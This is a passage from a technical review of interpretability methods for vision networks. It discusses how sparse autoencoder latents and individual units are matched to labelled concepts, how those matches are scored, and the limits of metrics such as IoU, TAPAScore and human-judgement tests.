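An SAE with more latents offers more candidates, so some will match a concept by luck. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues run the same search on an untrained SAE of the same size, with random weights. They then subtract the untrained SAE's average F1 over all concepts from the trained SAE's average. As expected, the untrained SAEs' scores rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents.

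A fair comparison between groups and single latents also requires the correction. With β = 1, the search starts from the best single latent and continues only while F1 rises, so a group can't score lower than that latent. The untrained SAE has the same advantage, so subtracting its score removes the advantage.

An untrained SAE can also test the metrics themselves. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, expecting any good measure of interpretability to drop. Their matching score did. Three older metrics gave mixed results:

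- The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. It barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained or random ones.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score trains a predictor to relate latents to labelled attributes. It had the same problem on bird photographs but not on everyday scenes.
- CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the original representation stay neighbours in the SAE's latents. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

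The comparison is a little harsh, because the first two metrics were designed for individual latents and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole SAE. The CKNNA result isn't surprising, since random projections often preserve distances well, but it means that a high CKNNA score is no evidence that the latents correspond to concepts.

### TAPAScore: editing one attribute

A latent can match a concept because it responds to something that usually appears with the concept. One latent matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis pictures, one of which had no ball. This latent would score well on a measure based on overlap as long as most tennis pictures contain balls.

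Klotz and colleagues therefore test the matched latents on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They compare the group's state before and after the edit, where 1 means that at least one of its latents fires and 0 means that none does. Δ_add is the average change, after minus before, in the group matched to the attribute that the edit adds. Δ_rem is the average change in the group matched to the attribute it removes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is

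TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose 100 edits each turn a plain breast into a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, Δ_add is 0.55. If the "plain" group switches off in 40 pairs and on in 10, Δ_rem is −0.30, and the TAPAScore is 0.85. The maximum score is 2, or 1 if the edits only remove things.

The pairs come from two image collections and were made with an image generator. CUB contains bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and provided 2,933 pairs. COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled objects and provided 2,534 pairs. The COCO edits only remove objects, because replacing a table with a car, for example, would make an unrealistic picture. People checked every COCO pair that was kept, but only those CUB pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected 10.7% of a sample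 of unflagged CUB pairs, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged pairs may be faulty.

TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. Groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone switched on or off in 21% of cases on CUB and 12% on COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but one unwanted switch in five is quite a lot for edits meant to change one thing. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in the TAPAScore, so it can be positive even when the latents are noisy.

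The OR rule also makes the test strict. If a group for "umbrella" includes a latent that responds to wet streets, the group keeps firing after the umbrella is gone, even if its other latents switch off.

### Larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

The main experiment compared four types of SAE, trained on vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 with six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. TopK keeps the 32 largest latent values for each image, and BatchTopK keeps 32 per image on average. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

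Groups of up to three latents matched concepts better than single latents for every type, with both networks and both collections. The groups still fell well short of linear probes trained on the original vectors, so the SAEs expose only part of what the networks represent about these concepts.

The effect of dictionary size was less uniform. These are the results for CLIP.

| SAE type | Size with the best match, CUB | Response to edits, CUB | Response to edits, COCO |
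|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then drops sharply | declines in large dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | 512 | follows the match | declines in large dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | 256 | follows the match | best at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly stable | declines only at 4,096 |

The clearest mismatch was in TopK on CUB, where larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded worse when the attribute changed. On COCO, across SAE types and sizes, the matching score's correlation with TAPAScore was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. With DINOv2, the response declined less in large dictionaries, and Matryoshka's response on CUB kept improving up to the largest sizes.

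Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which fits most of their results, but the best size may partly depend on how common the labels are. An average CUB image has 32 of the 312 attributes, so an average attribute applies to about 10% of images. If each image activates 32 latents, an average latent fires on 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 and on 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096. The latent and attribute rates are equal at 312 latents, which is between the sizes at which Matryoshka and BatchTopK peak. Finer labels might well favour a larger dictionary. Label frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK peaks at 2,048 with the same number of active latents.

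Overfitting is another possibility. On CUB, the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were worse at reconstructing vectors from new images, which suggests that CUB was too small to train them properly.

In a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents, keeping 16 or 32 active per image gave the best balance between matching concepts and responding to edits.

### When OR is wrong

Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a "striped belly" that an SAE has split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. But combining the two latents with OR doesn't recover this concept. A striped belly requires both latents to fire, while OR would also accept a bird with only striped wings or a plain belly. Even AND would only be approximate, since a bird with striped wings and a plain belly activates both.

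One of their failures looks like an example of this problem. Three of the four images that most activated the group for orange upperparts showed birds whose orange feathers were on their underparts. The latents responded to the colour regardless of its location, and adding more latents with OR can't make the group require the right location.

Combining units with OR can only add images, so recall never falls, which suits units that are too narrow. Combining them with AND can only remove images, so recall never rises, but precision may improve, which suits units that are too broad. To see the difference in the running example, suppose another latent responds to long muzzles and fires on 150 images, 75 of them dogs. It shares 60 images with the cluster latent, and 58 of those are dogs.

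| Pair of latents | Better one alone | Joined by OR | Joined by AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dogs, short-haired dogs | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Cluster, long muzzles | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The figures are F1 scores for "dog". The two narrow latents never fire together, so combining them with AND leaves nothing. The two broad latents have different false positives, so AND removes most of those errors.

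### What one unit, or several joined by AND, can isolate

Zhang and colleagues study AND in terms of where images lie in the representation space. In an SAE that uses ReLU, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the values in an image's representation vector exceeds a threshold, so it fires only on one side of a flat boundary in that space. Joining several latents with AND selects the region where all of them fire.

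Their conditions use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains a set of points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

- One latent can isolate a concept exactly when the hull of the concept's images doesn't meet the hull of all the other images.
- Some group joined by AND can isolate it exactly when the hull of the concept's images contains none of the other images.

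(For infinite sets, the conditions also count limit points of the other images.)

The first condition is stricter because a single flat boundary has to separate the concept's images from all the others. With AND, different latents can exclude different images. Each image outside the concept's hull can be separated from it by a flat boundary, and a finite number of these boundaries can exclude them all. An image inside the hull can't be excluded this way, because any latent that fires on all the concept's images also fires on everything in their hull.

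By the same argument in reverse, a group joined by OR can isolate a concept when the hull of the *other* images contains none of the concept's images.

For example, if cats are at 1 on a line, dogs at 2 and rabbits at 3, no single cut-off isolates the dogs, but "above 1.5 AND below 2.5" does. If dogs are instead at 1 and 3 and cats at 2, AND can't isolate the dogs, but "below 1.5 OR above 2.5" can.

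Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on clusters of points in two dimensions. For a cluster that no single latent could isolate, the best latent of a ReLU SAE had an F1 of 0.41, and four latents joined by AND reached 0.85. Adding a fifth excluded most of the cluster's points, and F1 fell to 0.09. Even the best group of exactly five reached only 0.67. A search that joins latents with AND therefore needs to stop when the score stops rising.

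The theorems establish which groups could exist, but not whether training produces them. They also don't carry over directly to TopK SAEs, where a latent can exceed its threshold and still not fire because other latents are stronger, which leaves holes in the region where it fires.

In realistic representations, the conditions may be too easy to meet. If each image is represented by a vector of 1,000 values, a flat boundary can split any 1,000 images into any two groups, barring special arrangements of the points. A formula that can use both AND and OR can isolate any finite set of distinct vectors by describing each image separately and joining the descriptions with OR. A perfect match therefore means little unless the group of units is small compared with the number of images it has to classify correctly.

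A small group of latents can also detect a concept missing from the SAE's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 vectors for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with and without the pictures of tench, a fish. When the pictures were included, a single latent of a Top-K SAE detected tench with an F1 of 0.98. When they were left out, the best combination of latents still reached 0.80. For a ReLU SAE, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74 (precision 0.94, recall 0.61). A good score for a group therefore doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept, because latents learned from other images can be enough to find most examples of it.

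### How many concepts groups can represent

If every concept needs its own latent, an SAE with d latents can represent at most d concepts. Groups raise this limit, since the same latent can belong to several groups. If each concept has a different group of at most k latents, the number of concepts is at most

C(d,1) + C(d,2) + … + C(d,k),

where C(d,r) is the number of ways to choose r latents from d. With 1,000 latents, the limit is 1,000 concepts for single latents, 500,500 for groups of up to two and about 167 million for groups of up to three. Broden's 1,197 concepts would need 1,197 single latents, but only 49 if pairs are allowed and 20 if groups of three are.

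Zhang and colleagues present this as a necessary condition. It ensures only that enough combinations are available, not that any of them fires on the right images, so real SAEs need far more latents than this minimum.

They also ask how many latents it takes to fit a concept tightly, so that the group does not activate on unfamiliar inputs in the empty space around the known images. This is a much more demanding goal than separating the concept from other labelled images. The fit can be made arbitrarily close only if the concept is convex. If its boundary is also smooth, the error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of latents and r is the concept's number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many latents in three dimensions, but about 1,000 times as many in 21 dimensions.

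### The best unit for a concept may have a different best label

The best unit for a concept may have a different concept as its best label. If the only latent related to dogs is the one that fires on the running example's cluster, it is the best latent for "dog", with an F1 of 0.67. But if the vocabulary includes "pet", the latent's best label is "pet", with an F1 of 0.83.

In their two-dimensional data, Zhang and colleagues chose the best group for each concept, then the best concept for that group. The second concept differed from the first in 69% of cases when the SAE had twice as many latents as input dimensions, and in 10% when it had 64 times as many. Nearly all the mismatches came from groups with an F1 below 0.6. So when even the best group for a concept matches it weakly, that match is a poor basis for naming the units.

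### One unit can beat the intersection of many

One option is to collect every latent that fires on most of a concept's images and join them all with AND. Zhang and colleagues call a latent a cover if it fires on at least 70% of the concept's images. Their toy example has eight inputs, of which the first five belong to the concept.

| Latent | Fires on inputs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
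| a | 1 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| b | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| c | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| a AND b AND c | 2, 3, 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Latent c, the cover that fires on the fewest inputs, is better than the intersection of all three, because latents b and c each miss one input of the concept and the intersection misses both inputs. The losses grow quickly with more covers. If ten latents each fire on 90% of a concept and their misses are independent, all ten fire on only 35% of it.

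For the Top-K SAEs trained on DINOv3 vectors of Imagenette, about half of the cases had no usable cover. Either no latent fired on 70% of the class, or the narrowest one that did also fired on more than half of all images. In another 38% of cases, the intersection of the covers held less than 70% of the class. Using only the smallest cover reduced that share to 3%. But the smallest cover covered the class without also covering another class in only 26% of all cases.

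A compromise is to start with the smallest cover and add other latents with AND only while F1 improves and the group still covers most of the concept. This resembles matching pursuit, except that it combines latents with AND rather than OR. Whether a concept gets one latent or several then depends on the data.

### A middle range of size and sparsity

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare directions instead of sets of images. They start with concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to reach an answer. Each labelled concept has a direction v in the representation space. An SAE recovers the concept if a few of its latents' directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, add up to roughly the same direction:

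v ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, with no α below zero.

They don't expect every latent to correspond to a labelled concept. The labels are a partial check on whether an SAE has found structure that people recognise. Reconstruction error can't show this, because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors equally well. They report a "sweet spot" in sparsity and dictionary size where SAEs best recover the supervised concepts. Klotz and colleagues got broadly similar results with a different test, but neither finding gives a dictionary size that suits every network and set of labels.

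This test must allow only a few latents to contribute. In a space with n dimensions, n + 1 suitably placed directions can produce any direction with non-negative weights. Without a limit on the number of latents, a large dictionary could therefore "recover" every labelled concept, including meaningless ones.

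## How labels, images and human judges affect the score

Mu and Andreas found a unit for vertical rails, but Broden has no label for them, so the unit's explanation came out as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They say the behaviour their formulas don't explain could come from noise in the activations, mistakes by the unit, or concepts missing from Broden. The IoU doesn't distinguish between these causes. In the running example, if the vocabulary lacks "pet", "dog" wins with an IoU of 0.50, and that score doesn't show that a missing word would have scored 0.70.

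### Letting a model draw the masks

Adding a concept to Broden means drawing masks for it by hand. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by using a segmentation network, which labels every pixel automatically. The network covered 1,825 concepts, but users couldn't add their own, and its masks were rough, with a mean IoU against the correct masks of 0.23 for objects and 0.54 for materials. A unit that fired on exactly the right pixels would therefore score only about 0.23 for a typical object.

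Open-vocabulary segmentation models accept any list of words, including words for things that were not labelled in their training data. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin use such a model to describe units in three steps.

1. The user writes one list of concepts for each level of detail, such as bird species, body parts and coloured body parts.
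2. For each list, the model gives every pixel the concept from that list that fits it best.
3. A beam search builds a formula of up to three concepts for each of five ranges of the unit's activation.

They compared the results with formulas based on human masks, using the same ADE20K images and the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365.

| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, model masks | Concepts shared by the two sets of formulas |
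|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores are close in every range, but almost half of the concepts differ in the highest one. The model's version has a slightly higher IoU there, but this doesn't mean it is more accurate, because each formula's score depends on its own set of masks.

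Some of the differences are harmless, such as a unit that is a "cdplayer" under the human labels and a "videoplayer" under the model's. Others are plain mistakes, such as vertical tanks that the model labelled as arcade machines. In other cases, the two labels rarely or never appeared in the same images, and La Rosa and Gilpin think both vocabularies lacked the right word.

The method is most useful where nobody has drawn suitable masks. For a network that identifies bird species, human masks had to come from ADE20K's scenes, and some units were labelled "pool table" or "car". A segmentation model limited to COCO's everyday objects gave labels such as "bird" and "animal". In the highest range, these labels had a coverage of 0.67 but a specificity of only 0.03. The open-vocabulary formulas had lower coverage (0.19) but higher specificity (0.13) and a higher IoU (0.077 against 0.029).

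A hundred people also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. When asked how many of the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions, they rated the COCO labels higher, by 3.83 to 3.32. When asked how many were relevant to telling birds apart, they rated the open-vocabulary labels higher, by 4.30 to 2.59. The first question measures something like coverage, so a general label like "bird" is hard to rate low because it applies to every picture.

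Users can add a word when they notice that one is missing. One unit first got the formula "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", but its images showed shop fronts. Adding words for shops and shop windows raised the IoU. Since the user chose these words after looking at the unit's images, some of the increase may not hold for new images.

The lists can also cause errors, because the model must give every pixel a concept from the list and so mislabels anything the list lacks. Broad and narrow words in the same list also compete. If a list for the running example contained both "animal" and the names of the three pets, and the model always chose the narrower word, "animal" would apply only to the 470 other animals, and its coverage of the cluster would drop from 0.95 to 0. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend separate lists for broad and narrow words. They also found that current models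 handle patterns poorly, partly because they are trained on images paired with phrases like "a photo of a" followed by an object. Vertical rails may therefore remain hard to label even with "vertical rails" on the list.

*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose the labels. Removing the named object from a picture cut the activation of two example neurons to nearly zero. The method depends on an image generator, so it can miss concepts the generator fails to draw.

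### Different images, different labels

Even with a fixed vocabulary, a unit's label depends on the probe images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same ResNet18 scene classifier with two parts of Broden, 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal. They ran Network Dissection on 123 units, and 60 got very different labels from the two image sets. Here are five of their examples, with IoUs.

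| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | plant (0.068) | potted plant (0.140) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The first two pairs are compatible, but the other three aren't. These units may respond to several unrelated things. If so, listing every concept above the usual threshold wouldn't have revealed it, because the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other.

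Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of images is the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K ones. In the running example, the neuron fires on 60 of 80 dogs and 30 of 40 cats. Suppose a second dataset has a tenth as many dogs and ten times as many cats, and the neuron fires on the same share of each kind of image. It then fires on 6 dogs, 300 cats, 5 rabbits and 5 sofas. The IoU of "dog" falls from 0.50 to 0.02 and that of "cat" rises from 0.27 to 0.72, so the best label changes even though the neuron is the same. Network Dissection would also adjust the firing threshold to the new images.

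The mix of images also affects how well a single unit appears to detect a concept. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, one unit of a scene classifier had an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane". It separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. But airplanes make up only about 0.2% of ImageNet, so if the unit has the same error rate on airplane images and other images, only about 1% of the images it picks out would show an airplane.

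Explanations of whole classes changed with the images too. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the network's answers from the concept labels. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

They also compared concept activation vectors, the directions that a linear model learns in order to separate images with a concept from images without it. For 32 concepts, the directions learned from each dataset separated the images well, with an average AUC of about 0.9. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. One explanation, from *Probing the Probes* (2025), is that a linear model can reach high accuracy by learning something that merely occurs with the concept, and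 that this differs between datasets.

Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend using probe images similar to the training images, but few datasets have the necessary labels, as in the bird classifier example.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "bathtub" assumes that the network detects those objects and uses them to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the objects are easier to detect than the room. They trained linear models to predict each concept from a ResNet18's representation, and compared the results with trained networks' performance at recognising the classes. They scored both by average precision (AUPRC), adjusted to the same label frequency for concepts and classes.

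The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, 37.5% for Places365's scene classes, 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species.

They then looked at ten random scene classes and the five concepts that contributed most to each class's explanation. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the class itself, and for some classes all five were harder. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts scored from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

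The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because their scores come from networks trained to recognise them, while the concept scores rely on an existing representation. However, using a representation trained on Places365 made no significant difference. If a model with access to the whole vector can hardly detect screen doors, a single unit labelled "screen door" probably responds to something else that tends to appear with them.

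### Can people learn a cluster?

One way to avoid the limits of a vocabulary is to ask people whether a cluster makes sense, without asking them to name it. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) showed participants ten images from a cluster and two new images, one of which belonged to it. Participants had to pick the one that belonged, so guessing would be right half the time. In a second version, a short description replaced the ten images.

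The clusters came from two networks trained without labels. SeLa assigns images to clusters during training, while MoCo's images were clustered with k-means afterwards. Each had 3,000 clusters of ImageNet images. The researchers tested ten clusters from each network at each of seven levels of purity, with 20 tasks per cluster and three participants per task. Altogether, 25,829 people completed about 12,000 different tasks.

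Purity here is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the cluster's ImageNet labels to the highest possible entropy. This scale is generous, since a cluster split equally among four labels scores about 0.8, and one split equally among 32 scores about 0.5. The running example's cluster would score 0.86.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven levels, with SeLa first and MoCo second.

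| Purity | Ten examples, random wrong image | Ten examples, wrong image from the most similar cluster | Description written by a person | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 / 89.8 | 55.3 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 78.3 | 78.7 / 83.7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 / 96.5 | 71.8 / 62.5 | 94.3 / 96.5 | 94.5 / 92.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 65.3 / 63.5 | 95.8 / 98.0 | 94.8 / 97.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 / 99.2 | 72.2 / 74.8 | 98.8 / 98.5 | 97.3 / 97.3 |

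The least pure clusters were also the hardest for people to learn. On clusters with a purity above about 0.5, people did nearly as well as on ImageNet's own classes (99.0%), even though no single label fitted those clusters. Some clusters also divided a label in a way people could see. For example, SeLa had separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball, which ImageNet puts in one class. The SeLa and MoCo clusters matched each other more closely (an adjusted mutual information of 0.44) than they matched ImageNet's labels (0.41 for SeLa and 0.37 for MoCo), which suggests that some of the mismatch with the labels reflects real structure in the images.

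It is easier to learn what the images in a cluster have in common than to tell the cluster apart from similar ones. When the wrong image came from the most similar cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. Laina and colleagues attribute this to there being three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, so many clusters probably split groups that belong together.

Descriptions worked almost as well as examples, and sometimes better. People may not see what ten blurry photographs have in common without the description "low quality photo". For the automatic descriptions, a captioning model wrote a caption for every image in the cluster. The program then chose the caption most similar to the cluster's other captions and least similar to captions from other clusters.

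A description can be too broad and still lead to high accuracy in this test. Suppose the wrong image is chosen at random, and participants pick the image that fits the description, guessing when both or neither fit. Their expected accuracy then equals the description's AUC with cluster membership as the true label. In the running example, that is 0.97 for "pet" and only slightly lower, 0.95, for "animal", even though "animal" is too broad.

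A harder test supports this concern. Laina and colleagues entered SeLa's descriptions into an image search engine and ran the network on the pictures it returned. With descriptions written by people, only 18% of the pictures landed in the right cluster out of 3,000. With automatic ones, it was 13%. (Some of the failures may be due to differences between web pictures and ImageNet.)

### Pointing at and describing latents

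Another weakness of tests with two options is that participants can answer by elimination if they also see images that *don't* activate the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Participants still got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

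This affects earlier results. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than the much older GoogLeNet. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline and conclude that ViT-B/32 ranks above ResNet-50. Another possible correction, dividing each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible, gives both about 57%.

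The 2026 study therefore uses tasks without a wrong option to eliminate. It covers six vision transformers, two trained with class labels and four "foundation models", meaning networks trained on broad data for many uses. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final representation of each network. They took 559 ImageNet images and chose the three latents that mattered most for classifying each one. Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activates the latent, nine real ones, and heatmaps showing where it fires. They then did one of two tasks:

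- click on the place in a new image where the latent should fire, or
- describe the latent in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

A click's score depends on the new image's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p₀ the same share for a pixel at the map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5·p/p₀ if p < p₀, and s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − p₀)/(1 − p₀) otherwise.

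Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a random click would average 0.75 − 0.5·p₀. If a latent fires in one small spot, p₀ might be 0.8 and the average 0.35, so the scale is somewhat strict for such latents.

A description's "plausibility" is its CLIP similarity to crops of the nine images, with 0.19 as chance. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. The results come from 13,400 responses by the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

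| Network | Training | Clicks (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

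All four foundation models scored lower on clicks, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on clicks and agreement, so people's confidence that they understand a latent is evidently a poor check on its label.

The size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers rescored the same clicks using heatmaps made with a second method, ViT-B got 73.8%, DINOv3 72.4% and CLIP 72.2%, and the smaller ViT-S dropped to 69.2%. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind ViT-B. The choice of images may also have helped the label-trained networks, since all the images came from ImageNet and the latents were the ones most useful for naming ImageNet's classes.

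Colin and colleagues report that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs its tasks, but six networks are too few to establish this, and the data are also compatible with a trade-off. The correlations with classification accuracy were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.60, and the correlation between segmentation accuracy and plausibility was −0.77 (p = 0.07).

Scores correlated strongly with how concentrated a latent's firing is within the image (0.82 to 0.99). Concentrated firing gives people one spot to look at, instead of leaving them to guess what matters across half the picture. Networks that match people on broad similarities, for example by placing a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass, also scored higher. Matching people on fine visual differences made no clear difference to the score.

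These results partly match the label-based ones. Label-trained networks also ranked first in the reverse-probing comparison, and training with labels made single dimensions more selective for most groups of objects. But when Markoff and colleagues clustered animal photographs, DINOv2's clusters matched the species labels much better than CLIP's did. People, however, found CLIP's latents easier to locate and describe. Both findings can be true because a network can place each species in its own cluster and still have latents that are hard to understand.

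Colin and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for treating a match with labelled concepts as if it were interpretability. Their comparisons with human similarity judgements don't test this criticism directly. A direct test would be to compute overlap scores for the same latents and check whether people do better on the high-scoring ones.

### Removing units

Freiesleben objects that overlap doesn't show how a unit affects the network's answer, and sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must change how the concept affects the network's predictions.

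Bau and colleagues (2020) removed units from a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They set the output of chosen units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network still told one type of scene from all the others. Guessing gives 50% on this test. The table shows the results for "ski resort", alongside accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

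| Units removed (of 512) | Ski resort against the rest | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important units for the ski-resort class cut its accuracy to 64.0%. These units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, which fit the class well. Across classes, removing the top 20 units for each class reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

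So the network relies on a small set of units for each class. The experiment is less informative about the concepts, because the researchers ranked units by how much removing them hurt performance on the class, not by IoU. Removing the units that matter most for "ski resort" should hurt performance on that class whether or not they match a named concept. Removal also eliminates all of a unit's responses at once. If the running example's neuron were important for some class, removing it would take away its response to 30 cats as well as 60 dogs, so the drop in performance wouldn't show that the response to dogs was what mattered.

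Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes had higher IoUs than units important to one class or none. This shows only a correlation between a unit's importance and its IoU. A stronger test would compare the effects of removing high-IoU and low-IoU units that contribute equally to a class.

Freiesleben was unconvinced by a 2018 removal study in which the average loss for a class was about 8%. The 2020 losses are much larger, partly because the researchers removed 20 units at a time. Those losses still don't meet his second condition, which requires choosing units by their concept and then showing that the concept's role disappears.

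Another experiment in the 2020 study used a generative adversarial network trained on photographs of churches. Such a network creates pictures instead of classifying them. This time, the researchers chose the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". Removing them cut the area of trees in the generated pictures by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood. Here the overlap score did pick out units with the expected effect, but almost half the tree area remained, so other units must contribute to trees too.

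Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. The effect of these units depends on the rest of the picture, which a label like "door" leaves out.

Context also matters in classifiers. Canizales and colleagues replaced the pixels showing certain concepts, such as the sea in pictures of ships, and the networks still classified 96% of the altered images correctly. The concepts were still present in the networks' representation vectors, apparently because the rest of the picture implied them. A mask of the sea therefore doesn't mark everything that leads a network to represent "sea", and a unit that fires outside the mask may still be responding to the concept.

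## Arguments for and against minimal concept sets

There are four main reasons to prefer the smallest adequate set of concepts. People can keep track of only a few concepts. Large sets can score well even when their words are arbitrary. Longer searches pick up accidental overlaps in the probe images. And the number of concepts a cluster needs may show how coherent it is.

### People can use only a few concepts

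Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The explanations covered four classes of a scene classifier and scored each class as a weighted sum of concepts. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts appeared in each of ten images. The interface computed class scores from their marks, and they then guessed the classifier's prediction. Another group saw example images of each class instead of concepts. The researchers used only images for which correct marks would lead to the classifier's prediction.

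| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people marked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

(For the concept groups, the last row counts how often the participants' marks gave the network's answer the highest score. Guessing would give 25%.)

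People missed more concepts when the list was longer. They spent less time on each concept, 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 with 8, so haste may explain part of the extra misses. Predictions hardly changed, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the study could have missed a real difference of ten points.

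Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, though nothing in the table changes suddenly at that number. The limit rests more on a second task, in which participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts gave the network's answer, and chose the one they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

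The limit also depends on the task and on how the concepts fit together. Participants had to check every concept in every image, but someone reading a description of a cluster doesn't. Ten words for sports grounds are easier to understand than "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", because a reader can replace the ten with one idea. The study is a good argument against explanations with hundreds of concepts, but it gives no reason to prefer two concepts to three.

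### Large sets can score well without meaning anything

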